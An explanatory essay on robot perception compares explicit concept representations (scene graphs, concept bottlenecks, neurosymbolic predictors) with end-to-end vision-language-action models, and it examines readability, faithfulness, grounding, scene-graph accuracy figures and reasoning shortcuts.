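# Do explicit concept representations make robot perception more transparent than end-to-end neural networks?

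## What explicit perception, end-to-end perception and transparency mean

Robot perception turns sensor readings, mostly camera images, into information that a robot can act on. In some robots, this information is a list of named objects, properties and relations that a person can read. In others, it stays inside a trained neural network as long lists of unlabelled numbers, and the only output is movement. The usual argument for the named list is that it makes the robot more transparent, which matters to anyone who must approve a robot for work near people or find out later why it broke something. But "transparent" covers several separate properties, and a robot can have some of them without the others.

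### A mug near the edge of a table

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a spoon from a table, and a mug stands in the way, two centimetres from the edge.

An *end-to-end policy* is a trained network that maps sensor input to robot actions without a human-readable stage in between. The camera image enters as pixel values, each layer combines the numbers it receives into a new list (an activation vector), and the last layer outputs motor commands. If the arm steers around a mug, some of those numbers must depend on the mug. But none of them are labeled, and the same numbers may represent the mug, the table and the spoon.

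The main current family is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe it as a vision-language model pretrained on material from the web and then trained further to output robot actions. They write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ combines the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's readings of its own body, and Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions. No term in the formula represents an individual object, such as a mug.

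Some networks first divide the scene into *slots*, which are learned vectors that each stand for one object or region. A slot-based system would represent this scene with one vector each for the mug, the table and the spoon. A person can check which pixels each vector covers, but the vectors have no names. In *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) describe one way to name an object's vector. They store a learned vector for each word, such as "orange", and measure how closely the object's vector points in the same direction. They identify relations such as "left of" with the same comparison, using a vector computed for a pair of objects.

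A symbolic system represents a mug through statements about it. A *concept* is a named, human-understandable property, object type or relation that a system reports as present, such as "mug" or "on the table". A *predicate* is a concept written as a true-or-false statement about particular objects, such as on(mug, table) or near_edge(mug, table). A useful record also includes a confidence score and a source, such as 0.94 from the front camera.

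Some working robots use such records. *ECoMEM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLA a memory made of them. For example, INSIDE(s2, s1) means that the object s2 is inside the container s1, and it is stored with a truth value, a status, a time and the supporting evidence. Human-readable rules govern the updates. Under one rule, a missed detection does not count as evidence that an object is gone, so a mug that disappears behind a cereal box keeps its last location.

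A *scene graph* puts the same statements on a map, with objects or places as nodes and relations as edges. A *neurosymbolic* system detects the symbols with neural networks and reasons over them with explicit rules or a planner. For example, if near_edge(mug, table) is true, a rule might have the robot push the mug inward before reaching past it.

Some systems fall between these types. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical VLAs, which split the policy into two models. The high-level model outputs an intermediate z, such as a written subtask or a path drawn on the image, and the low-level model turns z into motion. A person can read z, but it describes what the robot should do next, not what is on the table. The low-level model also receives the camera images, so the mug can affect the arm without appearing in z.

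### The concept bottleneck

Whether information has a way around the readable stage turns out to matter a great deal, and one design closes off that way completely. A *concept bottleneck* is a network layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before the network computes its output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions in a row:

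ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g maps the input x to k concept values ĉ, and f maps only those values to the output ŷ. In one application, x is a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the output is a grade of arthritis. For the robot, x would be the camera image, ĉ might hold values for "mug present", "mug on table" and "mug near edge", and ŷ could be a choice between a direct reach and a detour. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that because the image affects the prediction only through the concepts, a user can replace a mistaken concept value with the true one and get a corrected prediction.

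Koh and colleagues contrast this with two designs that look similar from outside. In the first, a network predicts concepts and output in parallel from the same input. It can display "mug near edge" accurately, but changing that value has no effect on the output, because the output isn't computed from it. The second design feeds both the concepts and the raw input to the output stage. Editing a concept then has some effect, but the raw input also influences the output directly, so nobody can change one concept in isolation. ECoMEM uses the second design. Its VLA receives memory records along with the camera images and the instruction, and learns from demonstrations how much to use each.

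In a strict bottleneck, everything passes through a narrow layer of k numbers, but only the labelled examples tie the number called "near edge" to edges. In joint training, the network minimises its error on the final output plus λ times its error on the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that as λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. Everything still passes through the narrow layer, but its numbers no longer have to match any named concept. Even with concept labels, a concept value can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem that researchers call *leakage*.

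### The symbol grounding problem

The question of what ties a symbol to the thing it names predates these systems. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, considered symbol systems in the strict sense, meaning sets of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on the tokens' shape. A person can interpret the tokens, but the rules do not use the interpretation. If on(mug, table) is renamed r7(k3, k9) throughout a planner, the planner will produce the same plans.

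Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, never to anything outside the dictionary. Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the system only needs to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right connection is almost the whole problem of cognition.

Harnad's own proposal builds from the bottom up. Sensors produce analog copies of what is in front of them. Learned or innate feature detectors then reduce these copies to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from non-members. The elementary symbols are names for those categories, and more complex symbols are strings of elementary ones. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors, and neurosymbolic robots today are built in roughly this way. He also expected such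 a hybrid to have no autonomous symbolic module, but most robots with a planner do have one.

Harnad wanted to explain how symbols could have meaning for the system itself. Robot builders only need the symbol "mug" to be active when there is a mug. But his distinction between behaving in accordance with a rule and representing that rule also applies to robots. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although it contains no representation of that rule. Similarly, an end-to-end arm that always slows down beside a mug near the edge of a table behaves as if it held the statement near_edge(mug, table). The behaviour alone is no evidence that the arm holds that statement.

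Roboticists faced this problem in practice because their planners needed to refer to one particular cup over time. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) named this task *anchoring*, which means linking a symbol to sensor data from the object it names and maintaining that link as new data arrive. They identified three operations (find, reacquire and track) and illustrated them on an unmanned aircraft watching traffic and a robot moving around an office. In *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, Coradeschi and Loutfi treat anchoring as the part of symbol grounding that concerns individual objects, such as "cup-22", and not general properties, such as "blue". Their anchor is a data structure containing a symbol, the latest percept of the object, and a "signature" that estimates the object's current properties.

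Coradeschi and Loutfi also show how such a record goes out of date. In their example, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrols a corridor and creates an anchor for each garbage can. When it sees a can again, it updates the visual part of the anchor and keeps the smell it stored earlier. If someone removes a can, its anchor gradually loses "life" as the robot fails to see the can when expected. Until the system deletes the anchor, the robot's world model contains a can that is no longer there. Coradeschi and Loutfi call their solution simple and say that it is conceptually unclear when a robot should drop an anchor. The same difficulty arises with a mug that someone has just carried to the sink.

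KnowRob, a knowledge base for household robots that Tenorth and Beetz presented in *KNOWROB* (2009), stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. Tenorth and Beetz complained that the big general-purpose knowledge bases had no link to a robot's perception and actuation, so they added "computables", small procedures that fetch sensor data or calculate relations when someone asks a question. For example, KnowRob computes on(mug, table) from the positions of the two objects rather than storing it, so an error in a measured position can produce a false statement. Some of the grounding came from radio tags on objects and magnetic switches in the cupboards of the test kitchen. KnowRob attached a confidence to each rule it learned from examples but did not carry that uncertainty into later inferences, so a user who read a conclusion several steps on could not see how uncertain it was.

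### Four tests of transparency

These histories suggest that "Can a person read it?" is too weak a question. It helps to separate four tests.

| Test | What it requires | For the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A person can see what the system represents without extra analysis | The display lists near_edge(mug, table) |
| Faithful | The displayed representation is what causes the behaviour | The arm takes a detour because of that entry |
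| Correctly grounded | A symbol is active when, and only when, the thing it names is present | The entry is true exactly when the mug is near the edge |
| Editable | Changing the representation changes behaviour in the way its meaning predicts | Set the entry to false, and the arm reaches straight across |

The activation vector of an end-to-end policy is trivially faithful, because those numbers produce the robot's movement, but people can't read it. Written explanations tend to be readable but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and warns that where an explanation has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

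That warning now applies to robots, since some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a "faithfulness gap" between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, looked for such a gap in a family of driving models. In 200 scenes, they compared a version trained on demonstrations with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The second version's sideways steering improved most reliably where its text was also better, but it also improved where neither version's text fitted the road and where the first version's text was better. The comparison is small and correlational, so it doesn't establish how much the text influences the driving, but it does show that better driving doesn't guarantee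 better explanations.

Foutter and colleagues define the stricter test as an intervention. If "lane keeping" is replaced with "turn right" in the model's reasoning, the planned path must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan by another route. They consider this test impractical as a training target, so they train for consistency between scene, text and action instead. They prove that a faithful model always passes the consistency check, but a model that bypasses its own text can pass it too.

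A record can also guide the robot's actions while being wrong about the world. Liu and colleagues showed this with ECoMEM by replacing specific descriptions of the objects to track with generic ones such as "an object". The memory records stayed as readable as before, but on one simulated task, in which the robot has to remember where an object is hidden, their agreement with the correct records fell from 98% to 20%, and task success fell from 86% to 24%. The VLA could not make up for the bad records, even though it still had the full instruction and the camera images.

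Grounding failures can be harder to notice when the final decisions stay correct. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since the car must stop for both. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The system's explanation, "red light, therefore stop", would accurately describe how it reached its decision, even though the car had stopped for a pedestrian.

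### What the robot perceived and why it acted

All four tests can apply both to what the robot perceived and to why it acted. Suppose the arm sweeps the mug off the table, and the log from one second earlier contains near_edge(mug, table) with a confidence of 0.94. An investigator can use the log to rule out a missed detection, but not to determine why the arm swung through the mug anyway.

An investigator studying ECoMEM would be in that position, because ECoMEM writes its records by explicit rules but uses a trained network to turn them into motion. The same can hold for a concept bottleneck, where f may be a small neural network, as in the X-ray model of Koh and colleagues.

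Other designs make a robot's decisions readable but not its perception. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts VLAs, whose competence is stored in frozen network weights, with robots that run programs written by a language model. An engineer can read such a program and see that it moves the mug before reaching for the spoon. But the program calls a detector to locate the mug, and the detector may be as opaque as any other network. More generally, Marra and colleagues point out that an explanation of a neurosymbolic system can be faithful to its symbolic reasoning without explaining how the network arrived at its symbols.

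A planner that works from explicit state can explain both what the robot observed and why it acted, at least down to the detectors. The KnowRob group already had this aim. *Knowledge Processing for Cognitive Robots* (Tenorth, Jain and Beetz, 2010) lists reasoning about the robot's observations and reasoning about why it performed an action as separate uses of a knowledge base.

### The case for each side

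Advocates of explicit state argue that a person can read it, check it against the scene and correct it before the robot moves. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues add in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* that engineers can explain the steps of a symbolic computation and prove them correct, whereas after-the-fact explanations of a neural network may be too unreliable to persuade users.

Defenders of end-to-end learning reply that a fixed vocabulary discards whatever its designers did not think to name, so a planner with symbols for "mug" and "on" but not "cracked" will treat a cracked mug like an intact one. They also argue that researchers can inspect a network after training. For example, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) records the internal activations of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, as they generate actions, to study how they process the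 words of an instruction.

The complaint about vocabulary concerns *coverage*, the share of what matters in a scene that the system's vocabulary can express and its detectors find. Ugur and colleagues concede much of this complaint. They write that a plan can be logically correct and still fail because the symbols lack the resolution that the situation needs. ECoMEM is a mild example. It beat the other robot policies on 15 of 16 simulated memory tasks, but a system that stored whole images did 8 percentage points better on the remaining task, which depends on a brief visual highlight. Liu and colleagues think the stored image may have preserved the cue.

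Inspecting a network after training also has limits, which Koh and colleagues raised in 2020. An analyst can't find "near edge" in a network that never learned the concept, and finding it doesn't provide a straightforward way to change its value and have the robot act on the correction.

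## How maps of named objects are built, how often they are right and what they omit

KnowRob got part of its readable record of a scene from radio tags and cupboard switches. In most recent robots, neural networks produce nearly all of such a record from camera images, so anyone who relies on the record also relies on those networks.

### From camera images to a list of objects

Researchers often compare new scene graphs with those from *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023). *ConceptGraphs* maps a room from a sequence of colour images, each with a depth value for every pixel and a known camera position. It uses only existing networks, without further training.

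A network called Segment Anything first outlines the regions of each image that look like separate things, without naming them. Another network, CLIP, turns each region into a feature vector. CLIP also turns text into vectors of the same kind, so a program can later measure how well a region matches the words "a mug". The depth values then place each region's pixels as a cloud of points in 3D space.

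The camera sees the same mug from many angles, so the system has to work out which regions belong to one object. It scores each new region i against every object j on the map that it partly overlaps:

φ(i, j) = (share of i's points within 2.5 cm of a point of j) + (½ + ½ cos(fᵢ, fⱼ))

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the feature vectors, and their cosine measures how alike they are. The region joins the object with the highest score if that score is above 1.1. Otherwise, it becomes a new object. When a region joins an object, the system pools their points and averages the region's vector into the object's.

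The system names objects only after the robot has finished collecting images. For each object, it sends the ten clearest image crops to LLaVA, a vision-language model, with a prompt to describe the central object. Gu and colleagues found these captions incoherent or unreliable across viewpoints, so they used GPT-4 to condense the ten into one. They instructed GPT-4 to treat an object mentioned several times as probably correct and allowed it to mark a detection as invalid.

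To find relations, the system measures how much the bounding boxes of each pair of objects overlap and keeps only a minimum spanning tree, which connects the objects with as few links as possible. GPT-4 then receives the captions and positions of each linked pair, but no image. From these it infers a likely relation, such as "a on b", and gives a reason. A wrong caption can therefore lead to a wrong relation.

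Finally, the system lists the objects as text, and GPT-4 picks the one that best fits a person's request. The robot then drives to that object's position or grasps the object.

### What a person can read and change

| Step | What does the work | What a person can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|
| Outline regions | Neural network | Outlines drawn over the image, without names |
| Describe appearance | Neural network | A vector, which means nothing to a reader |
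| Merge views | A written formula | The scores and the threshold |
| Caption objects | Two neural networks | The rough captions and the final one |
| Relate objects | Box overlap, then a neural network | The relation and the stated reason |
| Choose an object | Neural network | The list that goes in, the choice and an explanation |

Suppose the mug's caption reads "a small bowl". A person can correct the caption, and GPT-4 will then choose from the corrected list. But the mug's CLIP vector stays the same, so a search that compares vectors would return the same results as before. Correcting a relation would have even less effect. In the planner's list that Gu and colleagues print, each object has an identifier, the size and centre of its bounding box, a short tag and a caption, but no relations. A person could therefore change "mug on table" in the graph without affecting the plan.

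The captions affect the robot's choices. On a handful of requests with a negation, such as "something to drink other than soda", comparing CLIP vectors ranked the right object first 26% of the time, while GPT-4 working from the captions did so 80% of the time. In another trial, objects blocked a wheeled robot on every side, and GPT-4 used the captions to decide which ones the robot could safely push. The robot went through a curtain and pushed a basketball aside, but avoided bricks and an iron dumbbell. If LLaVA had captioned the dumbbell as a foam toy, the robot might well have driven into it.

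Relations between objects can matter too, if the planner receives them. Kuhn, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Scene Graphs for Object Grounding of Natural Language Commands*, asked language models to pick out the object a command refers to. In scenes with many similar chairs and tables, GPT-5 chose correctly for 73% of 74 commands when it had each object's name, colour and bounding box, and for 85% when it also had a list of relations. Simple rules computed those relations from the same bounding boxes, so GPT-5 could in principle have worked them out.

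When the planner also receives the camera images, the graph's contribution is harder to measure. In *Open-Vocabulary Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph for Robot Perception and Teleoperation Planning*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model an instruction and video frames, with or without a scene graph, and compared its plans with reference plans. The average similarity score was 0.170 with the graph and 0.164 without it. Wang and colleagues think the scores are low partly because correct plans were worded differently from the reference plans. Still, the small difference gives little reason to think the graph affected the plans much in that test.

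### Fixed categories and open vocabularies

Older scene graphs restrict which labels can be used. *Kimera* (2021) describes a graph with five layers for a single-storey building: a labelled surface mesh, objects and people, places, rooms, and the building itself. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Oberacker, Deitersen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fixed ontology because designers choose the layers and object classes in advance. A fixed ontology suits planners that need exact statements, such as is-cup(cup3), an example from *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-driven 3D Perception and Planning* (Agia, 2021). A program can easily compare such a statement with an answer key.

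One-word labels leave out a lot about each object. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, 2025) compares two systems on multi-step household tasks, in which a system must find the right object for each step. Hydra, a scene graph system with one-word labels, got 14% of the steps right even when given the correct labels. The paper's own system, whose machine-written descriptions contain errors, got 22%. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that detailed descriptions with some errors can be more useful for finding objects than correct one-word labels.

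Open vocabularies allow such detail, but their labels are hard to score. One ConceptGraphs caption is "a white, floral-patterned vase (or possibly a ceramic bowl)". If the correct label is "vase", a person has to decide whether the caption matches it. Gu and colleagues also ran an automatic test, in which they gave the system a list of class names and assigned each object to the class whose CLIP vector was closest. The average accuracy across classes was about 41%, but this tested the vectors, not the captions that the planner uses.

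Some researchers use another neural network to score the maps. Kim and Kim (2026), in *OP3DSG*, count an object as found if its predicted position overlaps the true one at all and the true label is among the three that CLIP places closest to the predicted label. For relations, they switched to a different language network because the one used in earlier work could not properly evaluate relational phrases. Changing the scoring network can change the scores even when the maps stay the same.

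Open labels also cause problems inside the graph. Oberacker and colleagues found that their system made separate entries for "grasp" and "grasping", and for "push" and "pushing". Kuhn and colleagues outlined two objects in colour in each photograph and had GPT-4o describe the relation between them in free-form text. Instead of "near", it wrote "left side of the table, closer to the camera", which is useless to a planner that has no record of where the camera stood, and misleading from the other side of the table. In another relation, it mentioned a "red chair" that was not in the scene graph, because it had taken the colour from the outline.

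On 119 commands written by people, GPT-5 found the right object 62% of the time with fixed relation words and 59% with free-form ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that free-form relations can express more but are generated too unreliably to help, though they note that their dataset was small.

### How often people judge the entries correct

Automatic scoring is awkward, so several groups have asked people to check the graphs. Gu and colleagues hired crowd workers to judge ConceptGraphs on seven scenes from Replica, a collection of detailed 3D models of real rooms. A caption counted as correct if at least two of three workers accepted it. On average, 71% of captions were correct, ranging from 65% to 78% across scenes, and 88% of relations were correct. The workers recognised between 23 and 60 valid objects per scene, and no scene had more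 than five duplicate entries. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the caption errors to LLaVA.

Wang and colleagues followed a similar procedure on the same seven scenes in September 2025. They built a graph from a single image at each of five random viewpoints per scene, and three annotators judged every object and relation by majority vote. The annotators accepted 74% of the objects and 67% of the relations. The share of relations accepted ranged from 95% in one room to 35% in one office. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the single viewpoint, from which much of a scene may be invisible.

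Another test used video of tabletop scenes in which objects moved, disappeared behind others or were joined by look-alikes. In these scenes, 66% of objects and 64% of spatial relations were correct. The system also linked each object's appearances from one frame to the next, and 61% of those links followed the right object and described the change correctly.

The 2026 results are similar. *OpenSplatGraph* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 73% for objects and 91% for relations, using the same measures as ConceptGraphs. Oberacker and colleagues tested a broader set of facts, including what an object is made of and what a robot can do with it. A person checked each generated fact against the image and marked 61% correct overall.

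| Test | Who judged | Objects correct | Relations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, whole rooms | Crowd workers, two of three | 71% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues, single views | Three annotators, majority vote | 74% | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues, changing scenes | People, against reference answers | 66% | 64% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not stated | 73% | 91% |
| Oberacker and colleagues | A human operator | Assumed correct | 61% |

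Small differences in this table mean little. Wang and colleagues compared their 74% with the 71% published by Gu and colleagues, but different people had judged different images. Oberacker and colleagues marked every object class as correct by default because they wanted to test only the later steps. If the detector mistook a box for a toilet, "toilet, has material, ceramics" still counted as correct. The overall score also includes the classes marked correct by default. Excluding them lowers the share of correct facts across all runs from about 60% to 56%.

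The system's accuracy varied by type of fact. It was right about materials 60% of the time and colours 57% of the time, but only 16% of the time about affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. It used a vision-language model for materials and colours, and a language model that was not given the image for affordances.

Stronger models would probably improve some of the figures in the table, because the models used were all small by current standards. LLaVA-7B produced the captions or object labels in 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 2025, while Oberacker and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model in 2026.

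An imperfect record can also be useful. When Oberacker and colleagues added their generated attributes to a plain list of objects, a language model found the requested object in a cluttered apartment 87% of the time, up from 73%. That is a good result for a robot that fetches things, but it would be less reassuring to an investigator who needs to know whether a particular entry was true.

### How errors combine

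Plans and investigations usually depend on whole statements. For "the mug is on the tray" to be right, the system must identify the mug, identify the tray and get the relation right. With the single-view figures from Wang and colleagues, and assuming that the three kinds of error are independent, the chance is

0.74 × 0.74 × 0.67 ≈ 0.37

A statement built from entries that are each right about 70% of the time would be right only 37% of the time. The same calculation gives 44% for ConceptGraphs and 48% for OpenSplatGraph. If the plan also requires the tray to be on the table, it depends on three objects and two relations, and the figure for Wang and colleagues' system drops from 37% to 18%.

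The independence assumption is doubtful, because a blurred or badly angled image can cause errors in both names and the relation at once. The errors would then be concentrated in fewer statements, leaving more statements fully correct. Without this assumption, the averages are consistent with anywhere from 15% to 67% of statements being fully correct, provided that objects in relations are named as accurately as objects in general.

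Wang and colleagues' test on changing scenes provides some evidence on this. The test counted a relation as correct only if both of its objects were correct. The system got 66% of objects right, so if its errors were independent, it could score at most 44% (0.66 × 0.66) on relations, even if it never chose a wrong relation word. It scored 64%, so either its errors clustered or it proposed relations mostly between objects that it recognised well. In both cases, 37% is probably too pessimistic for this system.

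If Wang and colleagues' annotators rejected relations between misnamed objects in the single-view test as well, the 67% already includes naming errors, and the multiplication counts them twice. The crowd workers who checked ConceptGraphs seem to have been more lenient. In one room they accepted only 66% of the captions but every relation, so they almost certainly approved some relations between misnamed objects, and multiplying makes more sense for that system.

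Mistakes about objects can also lead to larger mistakes about the relations between them. Kim and Kim removed the colour comparison that helps their system recognise the same part from different angles. The share of parts the system found fell from 84% to 79%, and the share of functional relations it found, such as a knob controlling a burner, fell from 51% to 40%.

### What the lists leave out

All the human checks above judged only entries that a system had listed. If a kitchen contains ten mugs and the graph correctly lists only one, its accuracy is still 100%. To measure coverage, someone has to independently list the objects in the scene and count how many the system found.

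Kim and Kim did this for a set of indoor scenes with 251 objects and 414 parts, such as handles, buttons and knobs. They added prompts to ConceptGraphs so that it could also list parts. It found 45% of the objects and 18% of the parts. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised the figure for objects to 53%, but the figure for parts fell to 17%. A better language model can interpret only what the earlier steps pass on, so it can't recover a button that they never outlined.

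Gu and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptGraphs sometimes misses small or thin objects. One possible cause is the matching formula. Suppose a table is already on the map when the system first detects a teaspoon lying on it. Every point of the spoon is within 2.5 cm of the tabletop, so the overlap term is 1. Almost any resemblance between the two then raises the score above the 1.1 threshold for a match, and the system merges the spoon into the table.

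Other omissions come from the design of the graph. A minimum spanning tree for 50 objects links only 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so most true relations never appear. OpenSplatGraph stores a dense map of feature vectors and adds an object to the graph only when someone asks about it. If nobody asks about the mug near the edge, the graph will not contain it, even if the cameras captured it clearly.

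A missing entry is especially dangerous if the planner assumes the list is complete. Agia describes the *closed-world assumption*, under which any fact missing from a planner's goal description counts as false. A planner that treats its map the same way will move an arm through the spot where an undetected glass stands.

A bounding box and a caption can represent a towel, but not how its folds lie or which corner is free to grasp. They also can't represent how slippery a wet mug is or exactly where it touches the hand. OpenSplatGraph labels one object as "on" another if their boxes overlap horizontally and the vertical gap is small, and as "inside" another if its box fits within the other's. These rules are easy to read and check, but they could label a ball on the floor between a table's legs as "inside" the table, because the ball fits within the table's bounding box.

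### Adding parts, function and time

Several newer systems try to fill these gaps. Kim and Kim's OP3DSG adds the parts of objects, what those parts control, and what a robot can do with them. The main obstacle was that standard networks tend to overlook parts. When they gave CLIP the phrase "a chair leg", it responded to nearly the same area of the image as for "a chair".

To solve this, they partly returned to the fixed ontology. They listed the parts to expect for common objects, so that when the system sees an oven, it also looks for an oven button, an oven door and an oven handle. This raised the share of parts found from 46% to 84%, and the share of functional relations found from 16% to 51%. But the system's coverage of parts now depends heavily on what its designers thought to list, and defenders of end-to-end learning make the same complaint about vocabularies in general.

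The 84% also comes from a lenient test that counts any overlap with the true position. When Kim and Kim required the predicted and true boxes to share at least 10% of their combined volume, the system found only 26% of the parts. A map can therefore correctly list an oven button without locating it well enough for a robot to press it.

*GESTO* (2026) points out that most scene graphs record what is present and where, but not when things happened or what people were doing with the objects. *3D Scene Graphs* (2026) defines a 4D scene graph as one in which any part carries a time. *Advances in 4D Representation* (2025) describes two ways to build one. A system can store a complete graph for each moment and link each object to its later copies, but this takes a lot of resources as the recording grows. Or it can give each object a single node that holds its whole path through time, which is far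 more compact. With either method, it is still difficult to match the detail of unstructured 4D models.

*ChronoGraph* (2026) describes a graph whose nodes are objects and the parts that a robot can act on. Each node has a name, a state and a position, and the graph represents how actions change the nodes. In such a graph, pulling a drawer's handle would change the drawer's state from closed to open.

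An operator who controls a distant robot sees the scene with a delay, so "the orange next to the hand" may refer to a different orange by the time the command arrives. Wang and colleagues handle this by storing in their graph when the camera captured each image and when the operator saw it. The planner can then look up the scene the operator had in view. With artificial delays of up to five seconds, the planner chose and located the right target in about 70% of 17 trials.

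DAAAM, a system by Gorlo and colleagues, covers much longer periods. It outlines and tracks objects ten times a second without naming them. A slower process then looks for the smallest set of images that includes every tracked object at least once, allows one extra image, and picks a clear view of each object. A captioning network describes the objects in batches. If the robot sees an object again, the system adds a new, timestamped description to the old ones, so a person can read how the object's appearance changed.

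Gorlo and colleagues tested it on recordings of up to 36 minutes, over routes of up to 1.6 km. A language model that searched the graph answered 71% of descriptive questions correctly, compared with 46% for the best version of a system that stores captions of video segments and 30% for ConceptGraphs. Its answers about location were much less reliable, with an average error of 42 metres, although the other methods compared had larger errors.

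DAAAM's record also has gaps that a reader might not notice. Descriptions arrive about ten seconds after the robot sees an object, so the latest entries describe the recent past. The system struggles with questions about small objects. It also did poorly on questions such as whether the robot had been driving on the left side of the sidewalk, because the language model had no tool for extracting the answer from the graph, which contained the necessary information. The captioning network tends to add typical details even when they are absent. For example, Gorlo and colleagues mention that it described elevator doors as having handles. This error is hard to catch by reading the record because doors usually have handles.

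Gorlo and colleagues also tested the language model with cropped images of the objects in place of the written descriptions. The model answered 78% of the descriptive questions correctly with images, up from 71% with text, but its average error rose from 42 to 50 metres for locations and from 1.8 to 2.4 minutes for times. Gorlo and colleagues conclude that text helps the model combine facts about place and time, while images are better for answering yes-or-no questions about how something looked.

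## When a concept's name can be trusted, according to theory

The people who checked scene graphs compared each entry with what they could see. Few robots will have someone available to do that, so it would help to know in advance whether a detector called "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians. According to theory, many neurosymbolic systems can learn the wrong meanings for their symbols and still choose the right action in every training example.

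### Learning concepts from final answers

A neurosymbolic predictor has the same two stages as a concept bottleneck. The concept extractor g predicts concepts from an image x, and the inference layer f computes the output from those concepts. In a neurosymbolic predictor, people write f in advance as logical rules, and training changes only g.

People often label only the final outputs, such as "stop" and "go" for a driving system, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Training then adjusts g until f(g(x)) matches these labels as often as possible, without comparing the value called "pedestrian" with actual pedestrians.

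Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the possible errors with a mapping α. It takes each combination of true concepts c to the combination that the extractor reports. A correct extractor leaves every combination unchanged. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping for which

f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data.

This definition excludes ordinary detection errors that lead to wrong actions, since better training can correct those. A shortcut still produces the correct final output, so training on final outputs provides no signal to correct it.

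### Twenty-seven mappings for one rule

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible scenes. If the extractor always gives the same report for the same kind of scene, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The rule excludes most of them:

| True scene | Right action | Reports that produce it | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
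| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |

That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that get every action right, but only one also gets the concepts right. Under one of the other 26, the system reports every pedestrian as a red light. Under another, it reports both a pedestrian and a red light whenever either is present.

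In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same output, they multiply the number of mappings by Mᴹ. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that the rules researchers use with BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, depend on 20 free yes-or-no concepts. Twenty concepts can form about a million combinations, but the rules decide only four yes-or-no actions, which gives at most 16 outputs. At least one output must therefore cover 65,536 combinations or more. For a network that can learn any mapping, the factor for that output alone has more than 300,000 digits.

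An engineer could correct the names after training by comparing the reports with a few labelled images, but only if the extractor gives each kind of scene a different report. In the two-concept example, this is true of five of the 26 shortcuts. These five only permute the three kinds of "stop" scene, so a lookup table could undo them. The other 21 give the same report for at least two kinds of scene, so renaming the reports cannot tell those scenes apart.

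Concept labels address the problem more directly. If annotators label the concepts in scenes with only a red light, and g learns to match those labels, that row of the table has one choice left and the count falls from 27 to 9. Also labeling scenes with only a pedestrian reduces the count to 3, and adding labels for scenes with both reduces it to 1. Empty scenes need no concept labels because the rule already determines their concepts.

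However, k yes-or-no concepts can form 2ᵏ combinations, and in the worst case annotators must label all of them. A flexible enough network could match the labelled combinations and still be wrong about the rest. Pretrained vision-language models can supply labels more cheaply, but Marra and colleagues warn that a system trained on those labels may inherit the pretrained model's mismatches between names and things.

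### Separate evidence for each concept

There are 27 possible mappings if the extractor can use the whole scene to set each value. Suppose instead that "pedestrian" can depend only on whether a pedestrian is present, and "red light" only on whether a red light is present. An empty road has to produce "neither", so neither detector can fire without its object. In a scene with only a pedestrian, the red-light detector therefore stays off, and the pedestrian detector has to fire or the car will not stop. The same argument applies to the red light, so only the correct mapping remains, even without concept labels.

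Researchers call this separation *disentanglement*. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested its effect on three kinds of neurosymbolic system that learned to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every pair of digits, and for each system the researchers kept 30 runs that fitted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the runs learned a shortcut when one network read both digits together, but none did when the network read each digit separately.

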